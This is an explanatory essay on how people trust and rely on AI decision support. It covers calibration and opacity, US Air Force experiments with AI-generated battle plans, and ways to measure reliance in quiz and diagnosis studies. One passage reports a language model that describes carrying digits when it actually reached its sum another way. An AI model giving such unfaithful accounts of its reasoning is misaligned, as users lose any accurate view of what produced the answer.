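# Trust in AI decision support when the reasoning behind fast answers is not understood

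## What it means to trust a tool that gives advice

AI decision support is software that gives advice or options to a person who makes the final decision. Doctors use it to help choose diagnoses and treatments, loan officers to score credit, and military staffs to make plans. Earlier tools mostly followed rules written by programmers. Many current tools are machine-learning models trained on large collections of examples, and some of these are language models, which answer in ordinary prose. The answer often comes within seconds, but the user usually cannot trace how the model reached it. Psychologists, engineers, computer scientists and philosophers have studied when people should act on advice whose reasoning they cannot follow, and when they actually do.

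In a hypothetical case, a doctor on a night shift in an emergency department sees a patient who is short of breath. The doctor suspects a chest infection and would rather wait for tests, but a tool that has processed the patient's record recommends treating at once for a blood clot in the lung. The recommendation took four seconds, and the screen doesn't show which entries in the record produced it. An untreated clot can kill, but the drugs that treat clots can cause serious bleeding.

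Suppose a tool advises a doctor whether to treat or wait, and its advice is right in 900 of every 1,000 cases. If she never acts on the advice, she decides as she would have without it, and the tool makes no difference. If she always acts on it, all 100 errors reach patients. That may still be an improvement if the tool is more accurate than she is, but her review adds nothing. The doctor and the tool together do better than the tool alone only if she rejects more wrong recommendations than correct ones. She has no time to work through the computation behind each recommendation, so she relies largely on trust when deciding whether to follow it.

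### Attitude, behaviour and the tool itself

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and machines, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". An agent can be any human or machine that acts on the person's behalf. Other researchers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. Lee and See chose attitude to keep trust distinct from beliefs, intentions and behaviour. They drew on the work of the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is therefore an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on the tool's advice.

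Doctors' trust in a tool often doesn't match their use of it. A doctor may trust the tool but not use it, because she doesn't have time to open it or is surer of her own judgement. She may also doubt the tool but follow its advice, for example because hospital policy leaves her little choice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI and concluded that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. If doctors rate their trust in a tool at six out of seven on a questionnaire, that is therefore weak evidence of whether they will follow its advice with patients, and weaker evidence of whether they will be right to do so.

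The useful terms for behaviour concern single pieces of advice. Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither can be identified from simple agreement between person and tool. If the doctor had already decided to treat for a clot, we can't tell from her agreement whether the tool influenced her. Researchers have therefore developed separate formulas for reliance.

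Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, not the user. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls a model trustworthy when it is capable of fulfilling a particular "contract", meaning something the user counts on it to do. Being accurate is one such contract, and treating patients of different races equally well is another. A tool can fulfill one contract without fulfilling the other, so a question about whether someone trusts a system needs to specify what they trust it to do.

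People can trust a bad tool and ignore a good one, so Jacovi and colleagues ask what causes the trust. If the doctor trusts the tool because it has performed well, her trust is warranted, because it would drop, at least in principle, if the tool got worse. If she trusts it because the screen looks polished, her trust is unwarranted even if the tool is excellent, because it would stay the same if the tool became less accurate. They also hold that trust cannot exist where the user sees no risk. A volunteer who labels film reviews with an AI's help and loses nothing by a mistake is not in the doctor's position, so readers of any laboratory study can fairly ask how much its participants stood to lose.

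### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Lee and See's term for the match between a person's trust and a tool's capabilities is calibration. On a graph with capability along one axis and trust along the other, calibrated trust is the diagonal. Above the line lies over-trust, where trust exceeds what the tool can do. Below it lies what Lee and See call distrust and other writers call under-trust. (Jacovi and colleagues use "distrust" more narrowly, for a positive belief that the tool may fail. A doctor who has never heard of the tool has no trust in it, but she does not distrust it either.)

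A person's trust can match a tool's capability on average and still be too high or too low in particular cases. Lee and See describe this with two further ideas, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When it is poor, a large drop in the tool's capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a part of the tool or a moment in its use. A doctor with high functional specificity trusts the tool on clots but doubts it on rare infections. High temporal specificity means the doctor trusts it less on a night when the laboratory system is down and the record lacks half its results.

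Suppose the doctor correctly believes that the tool is right nine times in ten, so she accepts nine recommendations in ten, with no idea which ones are sound. Out of 1,000 recommendations, she accepts 810 good ones and 90 bad ones, and rejects 90 good ones and 10 bad ones. Since the choice is to treat or to wait, rejecting a bad recommendation gives the right decision, so she makes 820 right decisions. If she had accepted every recommendation, she would have made 900. Even though her estimate of the tool's accuracy was correct, she made 80 fewer right decisions than if she had always followed it.

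At the opposite extreme, suppose a tool is right half the time, no better than a coin flip, but is always right about patients under fifty and always wrong about older ones. Anyone who knows this pattern can follow the tool's advice for younger patients, do the reverse for older ones, and never make a mistake. The example extends one in Jacovi and colleagues, who conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends much more on whether the user can tell its good cases from its bad ones than on its average score. That seems right wherever a person decides one case at a time.

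Even calibrated trust has not reliably led to better performance, according to the US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). One reason it gives, from work by Chiou and Lee, is that calibration stops mattering when person and machine do well and badly on the same cases. If the doctor misses exactly the clots that the tool misses, knowing when to doubt the tool doesn't help her, because her own judgment is no better on those cases.

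Two older terms describe a mismatch between how much people use automation and what it can do. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called over-reliance on automation misuse, and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They called neglecting or underusing it disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

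Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which are common when designers overlook how rare the thing they want to detect is. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain condition, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of those who have it but also goes off for 1 per cent of those who do not. In 1,000 patients it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those will be false. Staff who learn to ignore it are responding sensibly to what they have seen, but they will also ignore it when a patient has the condition. Parasuraman and Riley used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who work with the machine. They thought that abuse could promote both misuse and disuse. If so, some of the responsibility lies with designers and managers rather than the user.

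### Why the user cannot see where the answer came from

Opacity is the user's inability to see or follow how an output was produced. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2019) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, in which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that bear on whether to believe the result. The same tool can therefore be more opaque to a doctor than to the engineer who built it, and it can become less opaque to the doctor with study.

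Secrecy is one source of it. Developers withhold information for commercial and other reasons, and they have become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and computing power among the least disclosed subjects. Part of that fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable. But the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, follows six companies across all three editions. Meta and OpenAI dropped from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth, while Anthropic and AI21 rose to the top two, which suggests that secrecy is to a fair extent a choice.

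Users who lack expertise also have trouble judging a tool's advice, even when its reasoning is fully disclosed. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a small decision tree, a model that works through a short series of branching questions. A layperson can follow the branches but cannot judge whether the questions are the right ones to ask about a difficult medical case.

The model's scale also makes its recommendations hard to explain. A large language model produces each word through arithmetic on billions of stored numbers, and no one, including the people who trained it, can examine all of those steps and say what each contributed. Even with access to the numbers and a degree in machine learning, the doctor would be hardly any closer to knowing why this patient got this recommendation.

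Speed makes all of this worse, because Humphreys's definition depends on what a person knows at the time. US regulation of medical software reflects this. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, explains that a 2016 law excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device. *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes one condition: the software should let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA said that software for time-critical decisions may not meet this condition. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, observes that the agency still has not defined "time critical", though the doctor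 with four minutes is clearly near the limit.

Language models pose a different problem because they readily explain their reasoning, and the explanation may be untrue. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that added 36 and 59. Researchers who looked inside it found that it had partly used a kind of lookup for "something near 36 plus something near 60". When they asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. An explanation is called faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) explains that unfaithful explanations are easy to miss because people normally take a fluent explanation as evidence that the speaker understands the subject. A doctor who reads one may think she has seen the tool's reasons, whereas she would know she had not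 if the tool gave no explanation.

### Four grounds for relying on advice

It can be reasonable to rely on a result without understanding the process that produced it. People take medicines whose chemistry they could not explain, but they have some grounds for doing so. A person could have broadly four grounds for trusting AI advice: the tool has a good track record, the person has checked the answer, they understand the reasons for it, or an institution vouches for the tool.

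The philosophical case for trusting a tool on its track record is called computational reliabilism. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states that a person is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, adds that the evidence of reliability can come entirely from outside the algorithm, from how people tested, built and maintained it, so nobody has to see the inner workings. The difficulty is showing that the system is reliable "for that task". Jacovi and colleagues stress that a test result supports trust only if the test cases resemble the ones the user will meet. For example, a tool that scored 90 per cent on daytime patients at a university hospital has no track record yet with the patients the doctor sees at three in the morning.

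Checking the answer, where possible, avoids this problem. In August 2026 OpenAI released proofs of ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, found by an internal version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model also wrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A mathematician who has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one can trust the proof without knowing how the model found it. Few decisions can be checked this way. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever explanation comes with the answer. The doctor could check for the clot with a scan, but the advice was to treat before the scan.

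Understanding a model's reasons takes more than reading them. According to Jacovi and colleagues, the user has to grasp the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning has to match what the user already considers a sound way to decide. They compare the model to a doctor who cites studies. The patient need not understand the studies, but they must be respectable and support what the doctor claims. A patient who didn't check the citations would be just as reassured by invented or irrelevant ones.

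Most people come to trust experts because an institution vouches for them. Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, not because they have assessed the individual. A regulator's approval or a hospital's own trial can give people similar grounds to trust software, but those grounds are only as good as the institution's testing or understanding. The American rule on decision support in effect lets clinicians' own review replace the regulator's, since software can fall outside device regulation if clinicians can review the reasons for its advice.

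Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases and can be fragile when it rests on only one. Some bases, such as a track record or an institution's approval, mostly describe the tool in general. They can justify believing that it is right nine times in ten, but to find the cases where it is wrong, the doctor needs something that varies from patient to patient. This could be a check she can carry out, a reason she can assess, or a record detailed enough to show that the tool does badly with patients like this one. When advice arrives in four seconds from a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, she tends to have only the tool's overall track record and the institution's approval to rely on.

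## US Air Force battle managers and plans written by AI in seconds

Air battle managers in the US Air Force direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. They also draw up courses of action, which are plans for meeting a commander's aim with the forces available. In 2025 the service began testing AI tools that produce these plans in seconds, at a series of two-week events in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Like doctors who use AI advice, battle managers must decide whether to trust answers whose reasoning they may not understand, but they have more options to compare.

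Each of the 2025 sprints covered one kind of decision. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), crews first work through a simulated battle with the tools they use at their home stations, which gives the Air Force a baseline. Software teams watch them, write AI tools for them, and test the tools with the crews in slightly different battles.

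### Three experiments in 2025

In the DASH 1 experiment in April, American and Canadian crews had to decide how to respond to each thing that appeared in the battle, such as whether to strike, rescue or resupply it. Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the experiments, gave the results in AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. With the tools, crews decided in a seventh of the time on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

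Part of that gain may come from practice. The crews went through one battle without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, so they had already practiced when they got the tools. A second group that fought both battles without AI would have shown how much practice helped, but neither article mentions one.

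DASH 2 followed in July, and crews had to pick the best available weapon for each target. Six companies and one Air Force team built the software. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the event, described the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the algorithm generated ten courses of action in "roughly eight seconds", while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three. But he said the algorithm's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of software choosing an infrared weapon without allowing for cloudy weather, which can blind the weapon's sensor.

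The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more positive. It reports that the software took under ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than crews working alone, and was about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

The two accounts match on the software's speed but differ on how many more plans it produced. Ten plans is a little over three times as many as three, not 30 times. But 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, a hundred times Claude's figure for the crews. The speed-up also varies. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than sixteen minutes, but Col. John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, called the machines "sixteen-fold faster" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force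 DASH wargame* (2025). An airman in the same article said the unaided process took about ten minutes. Claude was speaking from memory, perhaps about one tool, and Ohlund may have averaged over several or counted some of the crew's time. None of the accounts includes the data needed to explain the differences.

Their reports on quality are easier to reconcile, because software can make many mistakes without making more than people do. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and according to the Department of War, a single fix to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, an average of three plans in a list of ten are invalid. The release does not include a comparable percentage for the crews.

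Missing data probably caused the weather mistake. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the sprints, told DefenseScoop that some answers were inaccurate because the Air Force hadn't given the software any weather variables. Human review should help here, since a battle manager may know that the sky is overcast. But if the software generates ten plans without weather data, they can all share the same error, and cloud could rule out every infrared weapon in them.

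In DASH 3, that autumn, American, Canadian and British personnel planned whole sequences of actions. Their problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans. The tools took less than a minute and the people about 19 minutes.

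Ohlund qualified this result in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and outside their "comfort zone". Most had trained for Air Force operations in the air, and they had an hour to solve problems that also involved other services' forces. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of background, from the commander's intentions to tables of missile statistics, and the people forgot or misremembered some of it. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. Ohlund added that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses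 of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can execute.

The 48 per cent score came from hurried people working on unfamiliar problems, so it is a poor guide to how experienced staff handle familiar ones. The 97 per cent score is for the best tool only, and neither account gives scores for the rest. When several tools compete, the winner tends to look better than it is, because luck helps decide which one wins. The test also left out much of the weather because the simulation couldn't fully handle it. Staff announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand, so the score doesn't show whether the software could now choose weapons suited to cloudy skies.

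Some of these caveats also describe real battles, though, which are stressful and produce unfamiliar problems. Software that retains all 20 pages has an advantage there. The data preparation seems the more serious caveat, because there may be no time to translate the guidance during a war.

### How much of the speed survives checking

Claude expected people to go on checking the plans "for the foreseeable future", but the eight seconds do not include that work. None of the accounts gives the time a check took. The table shows how checking could affect the total time if software generates ten plans in eight seconds and the crew then checks one, three or all of them. It assumes that every plan takes equally long to check, and that the 16 minutes a crew spends on its own three plans already include checking, since people tend to check a plan as they write it.

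| Time to vet one plan | Crew vets one | Crew vets three | Crew vets all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 38 s | 1 min 38 s | 5 min 8 s |
| 90 seconds | 1 min 38 s | 4 min 38 s | 15 min 8 s |
| 3 minutes | 3 min 8 s | 9 min 8 s | 30 min 8 s |
| 5 minutes | 5 min 8 s | 15 min 8 s | 50 min 8 s |

A crew needs 16 minutes to produce its own three plans, so vetting all ten AI plans saves time only if each takes less than about 95 seconds to check. At three minutes per plan, the crew could have written and checked its own three plans in roughly half the time. If the crew's own plans also need a separate check, the break-even point rises to about 136 seconds per plan, which is still a short time to decide where to send a weapon.

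Faster software would hardly help at this point, because generating ten plans takes eight seconds and checking them at three minutes each takes half an hour. Better plans would save more time. If a crew works down the list until it finds a viable plan, flaws fall at random, and the crew spots every one, it has to check about 1.4 plans on average when 70 per cent are viable and 1.1 when 90 per cent are. At three minutes per check, the single fix that one company missed in DASH 2 would have saved nearly a minute per problem.

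In practice a crew may want only one good plan, and the tools in DASH 2 ranked theirs. A crew that spends three minutes on the top plan and uses it finishes about five times faster than by hand, but it relies on the ranking as well as on the plan. It has no real alternative, because vetting all 300 options for a problem at three minutes each would take 15 hours. Even a crew that reads the top three plans relies on the ranking to rule out the other 297.

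This arrangement is close to what Ohlund calls a human "on the loop" in AFCEA's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. The computer makes, prioritises and sequences the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions. A human "in the loop", by contrast, takes part in creating the decision. Working on the loop is faster, but the person has to find the assumptions the plan depends on, which they would already know if they had spent 16 minutes building it.

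The best clue to how long the whole process takes comes from May 2026, when the Air Force ran a larger event called MASH (the M stands for "Multi"). MASH joined tools for the three DASH decisions into one sequence. The software identified possible actions, matched weapons and other capabilities to them, and then built the plans. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley), Capt. Adam Sochia recalled that a week earlier one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour. With the tool, they completed five or six in the same time.

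That works out at roughly ten minutes each. This is one officer's estimate, and it compares a team with itself after a week's practice. But a five- or six-fold gain is much closer to the seven-fold gain in DASH 1 than to a factor of 120. One would expect this if the software answers in seconds and people spend most of the ten minutes reading, checking and deciding.

Combining tools also gives the crew more to check. If each of the three steps were right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time, and the crew would have to look for the fault in three places. The real figures for MASH may be better or worse. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund reported a significant acceleration in decisions but described the data analysis as "ongoing" and gave no figures for the quality of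 the plans.

### Trust among airmen

Most of the evidence on trust from these experiments comes from participants' remarks. According to Henley, scepticism was common at the start of DASH 3 and trust then grew steadily. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, an operator, had doubted that software could help with something as "difficult and nuanced" as building battle plans. After working with the tools, Nguyen found them easy to use and described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation. This experience increased Nguyen's trust in the system.

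That seems a sensible way to treat a draft, because someone who expects to finish a plan has a reason to read it closely. But a press office has a reason to quote a skeptic who was won over, and ease of use is a reason to like a tool rather than to believe its plans. Henley gives no trust ratings and describes no trial with a worse tool, which could have shown whether the operators' trust was warranted. The same goes for DASH 2, where the software often displayed reasons for its rankings. DefenseScoop reported that this gave battle managers more confidence, but it could have made them more confident in the bad recommendations too.

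By contrast, The War Zone recounts that when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested AI assistants in fighter jets some years ago, at least one pilot turned the assistant off before it could do anything, convinced that it would endanger him. This was a clear case of disuse if the assistant was sound, but a good decision if it was faulty. The War Zone doesn't report which it was.

DARPA (2023) also described more systematic work to measure how well pilots trusted an AI agent to fight at close range while they managed the wider battle. Test pilots made numerous live flights in L-29 training jets for this work. In separate dogfights over Edwards Air Force Base, AI flew an experimental jet, the X-62A, with safety pilots on board who could disengage the AI. They never had to, according to the U.S. Air Force. This is better evidence about safety than about trust, because a pilot who distrusts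 the AI may still have no reason to disengage it.

The number of people who use AI is an equally rough guide to trust in it. The War Zone cites a Pentagon official's figure that fewer than 50,000 of the department's 3 million personnel used some form of AI in their jobs, and suggests that troops may be less inclined than others to trust it. But some of those who didn't use AI may have had no approved tool for their work.

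By September 2026 the Air Force's plans depended on airmen's trust, according to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026). Tucker argued that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. At a large Air Force conference that month, Michael Hiatt of the company Epirus said that trust in a system is crucial when an operator has only seconds to respond to a drone attack (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). Hiatt was talking about the type of weapon his company makes, so this is partly a sales pitch. But a battle manager with seconds to act can't spend three minutes on each plan, so any checking has to happen beforehand, in testing and training.

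Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, had made a similar point in July about drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. He saw simulations and exercises as the key to operators' trust in the drones, according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026). Whether that produces calibrated trust depends on whether the exercises include bad plans as well as good ones. Crews can learn to recognize bad plans by seeing them, but may just learn to say yes if they see only successful demonstrations.

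Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who has overseen the Air Force's battle management programmes, said the aim was "high trust human machine teams" in the Air & Space Forces Association's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*. He was more cautious in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, arguing that the service could start with narrow uses, where people still have a "fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like and can check the AI's work.

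That advice is hard to apply to DASH 3. The best tool beat the crews by a wide margin on problems they didn't know well, and they would have had to check its plans using the same knowledge that had produced viable plans only 48 per cent of the time. After DASH 2, Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he valued software that suggested options he wouldn't have thought of, such as a space sensor in place of a reconnaissance aircraft, but that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He might still judge such a suggestion well, because recognising a good plan can be easier than inventing one, but he might also miss a limitation that a satellite operator would notice at once.

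### Whether crews can tell good plans from bad

The published results measure speed and the number and quality of plans, but not whether crews could tell good plans from bad. The 97 per cent in DASH 3, for example, describes the software's plans, not the ones a crew picked after reading them. The Air Force may know more than it has released, since the Department of War says researchers collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2.

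The 2026 events have not filled the gap. At MASH, the operators' job included stress-testing the software's logic and finding its limitations, according to Henley, who gives no count of the flaws they caught or missed. The Air Force held another DASH in July, with a Space Force member leading the crew. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes its research lead, Elizabeth Frost, as finding that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources, but Henley again gives no figures on plan quality. Ohlund described a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more like war but harder to score, because the evaluators first have to agree on which plans are good.

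In the meantime, the Air Force is using such tools in wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, the service's director of studies and analysis, said in late November 2026 that it was using them to explore courses of action for the American side and planned to apply them to the opposing side as well.

Evaluators could make the missing measurement by scoring every plan on the screen, recording which one the crew chose, and comparing the share of viable plans among those listed and those chosen. If 70 per cent of the listed plans are viable, the crew's review has added nothing if 70 per cent of the chosen plans are viable too, and a lot if 95 per cent are. A battle manager with ten plans is better placed than a doctor with one recommendation, because rejecting a good plan does little harm when there is another good one on the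 list. The test gets harder to run as the software improves. If 97 per cent of plans are viable, a crew meets about one bad plan in every 33, so the evaluators would need hundreds of plans or would have to plant some bad ones.

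## Measuring reliance: quiz teams advised by two AI systems

To judge whether people use AI advice well, researchers need to know what those people would have decided in each case without it. The Air Force hasn't published that information, but a study of quiz players, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), has. In two trivia tournaments, human teams answered each question on their own, saw the answers of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. When a team's first answer was wrong and an AI could have helped, the team missed the chance 3.9 per cent of the time. When its first answer was right, the AI answers led it to a wrong one 1.7 per cent of the time. Both rates look very low, but they were much higher in a small group of cases, and other ways of counting give different numbers.

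### The tournaments

The 23 players had from one to more than seven years of competitive experience, and several had appeared on national game shows. They formed nine teams and played 24 games. Entrants in an open competition built the 16 AI systems from language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each team picked two systems as teammates and knew them only by nicknames such as Magicarp, so the players had to learn from experience which ones were good.

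In the first part of each round, a moderator read out clues that went from hard to easy, and any player, human or AI, could buzz in with an answer. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question, so players could mute an AI, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. One team muted its AI after it answered "Willy Wonka", with 90 per cent confidence, to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, when the right answer was Christ. The researchers estimated that muting earned eight of the nine teams more points than leaving their AIs on would have. But only 9 per cent of mutes came at the best moment, and 73 per cent came too late.

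A team that won this part got a three-part bonus question. For each part of the bonus, the players agreed on an answer without help, and nobody told them whether it was right. They then saw both AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer, the only one that counted. For one question, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They answered nitrogen. One AI gave carbon, with 93 per cent confidence, and the other gave nitrogen, with 87 per cent. The players kept nitrogen, which was right.

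### How an advice-taking experiment works

The bonus questions follow a design that psychologists developed in the 1990s to study how people take advice from each other. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for medical diagnosis, with one AI adviser at a time. Each of 46 British adults read a fictitious patient's symptoms and chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever. They then saw an AI's diagnosis and could keep or change their answer. Each participant did this 120 times, 60 with each of two AI tools. The researchers then compared the first answer, the advice and the final answer with the correct diagnosis.

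The researchers chose the advice so that exactly half was wrong, although the two tools had been right about 82 and 73 per cent of the time in testing. This provided enough bad advice to study, but participants received much less reliable advice than they would have in normal use.

The first answer shows whether the advice changed anything, but it isn't a perfect baseline. One of von Felten and colleagues' two tools had learned mostly from dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often. As the experiment went on, participants working with that tool chose dengue more often in their first answers, before seeing the tool's advice on the case. By then, their first answers no longer showed what they would have decided without ever using the tool.

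### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures, which use only the cases where one side is right and the other is wrong:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

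Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on each. Suppose someone makes 200 decisions with an AI's help, with these results:

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | What the person does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | Keeps the answer | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches in 22, keeps the answer in 18 | 22 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Holds firm in 14, switches in 6 | 14 |
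| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 22/40, or 0.55, and relative self-reliance is 14/20, or 0.70. The person ends up right in 156 of the 200 cases (78 per cent). Alone, the person would have been right in 140 cases (70 per cent) and the AI in 160 (80 per cent). With perfect discrimination, the person would have chosen the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it, and would have been right in 180 cases (90 per cent).

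This assumes that answers do not change in the 140 cases where the person and the AI are both right or both wrong. But someone might drop a right answer even though the AI supports it, or think again and solve a problem that both had got wrong. The quiz teams found the right answer in 5.5 per cent of the cases where neither they nor the AIs had been right at first.

The person in the example gained 8 percentage points from the AI but would have done even better by copying it every time. In the 60 disagreements, the person overruled the AI 32 times, rightly in 14 cases and wrongly in 18, and so finished four correct answers behind it. To beat the AI with the same relative self-reliance, the person would have had to switch to the AI's answer in at least 27 of the 40 cases where only the AI was right.

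Accuracy alone would not show how the person reached that score. Someone who switched in 36 of those 40 cases and never resisted bad advice would also finish with 156 right answers. The first person needs help listening to the AI more, while the second needs help doubting it more.

Either measure can also mislead without the other. A person who switches at random will switch equally often for good and bad advice. The person in the example switched for 55 per cent of the good advice and 30 per cent of the bad, which shows some ability to tell them apart. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, participants using the tool without the dengue bias averaged 0.55 for relative AI reliance and 0.58 for relative self-reliance, so they followed 55 per cent of the good advice and abandoned their own right answers in 42 per cent of the cases with bad advice. With the biased tool the averages were 0.12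 and 0.75. The higher relative self-reliance doesn't show better judgement, because these participants mostly ignored the advice and gave up a right answer 25 per cent of the time but a wrong one only 12 per cent of the time.

### Why agreement does not show reliance

Counting how often people's final answers match the AI's correct advice is simpler, but it includes answers they would have got right on their own. In the example, the person matched 142 of 160 correct recommendations, or 89 per cent, but someone who never saw the AI's advice would have matched 120, or 75 per cent. If each question had only two possible answers, someone who never saw the advice would also have matched half of the AI's wrong advice, which a study that counts matches would record as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed judged reliance by whether the final answer followed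 right advice and rejected wrong advice, regardless of the first answer. Another 10 used Schemmer and colleagues' measures.

Leaving out the cases of agreement also has a drawback, because agreement can affect people too. If an AI repeats a doctor's mistaken diagnosis, she may stop looking for another one. Neither of Schemmer and colleagues' measures would capture this, since her answer never changed and the AI's advice was also wrong. The quiz study could detect some of this effect because its teams had two advisers, so one could repeat a team's mistake while the other gave the right answer.

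### Where the quiz teams went wrong

The players' own first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time. Someone who chose at random between a team's two AIs would have been right 59.4 per cent of the time, and someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 77.6 per cent of the time. The final answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time. Researchers call this result complementarity, where people and AI do better together than either does alone.

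Gor and colleagues give the two kinds of error for different situations. (Their counts add up to 1,664 cases, although they report 1,440 decisions elsewhere, so the exact rates are a little uncertain.)

| Team's first answer | AIs' answers | Cases | Team's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | All cases | 998 | 3.9% |
| Wrong | One repeated the mistake, the other was right | 31 | 64.5% |
| Wrong | Neither repeated the mistake | 967 | 2.0% |
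| Right | All cases | 666 | 1.7% |
| Right | At least one agreed with the team | 604 | 0.5% |
| Right | Neither agreed with the team | 62 | 12.9% |

These percentages amount to about 39 missed chances, 20 of them in the 31 cases where an AI had repeated the team's mistake. Confident teams did worst in those cases, keeping their wrong answer in 17 of 21.

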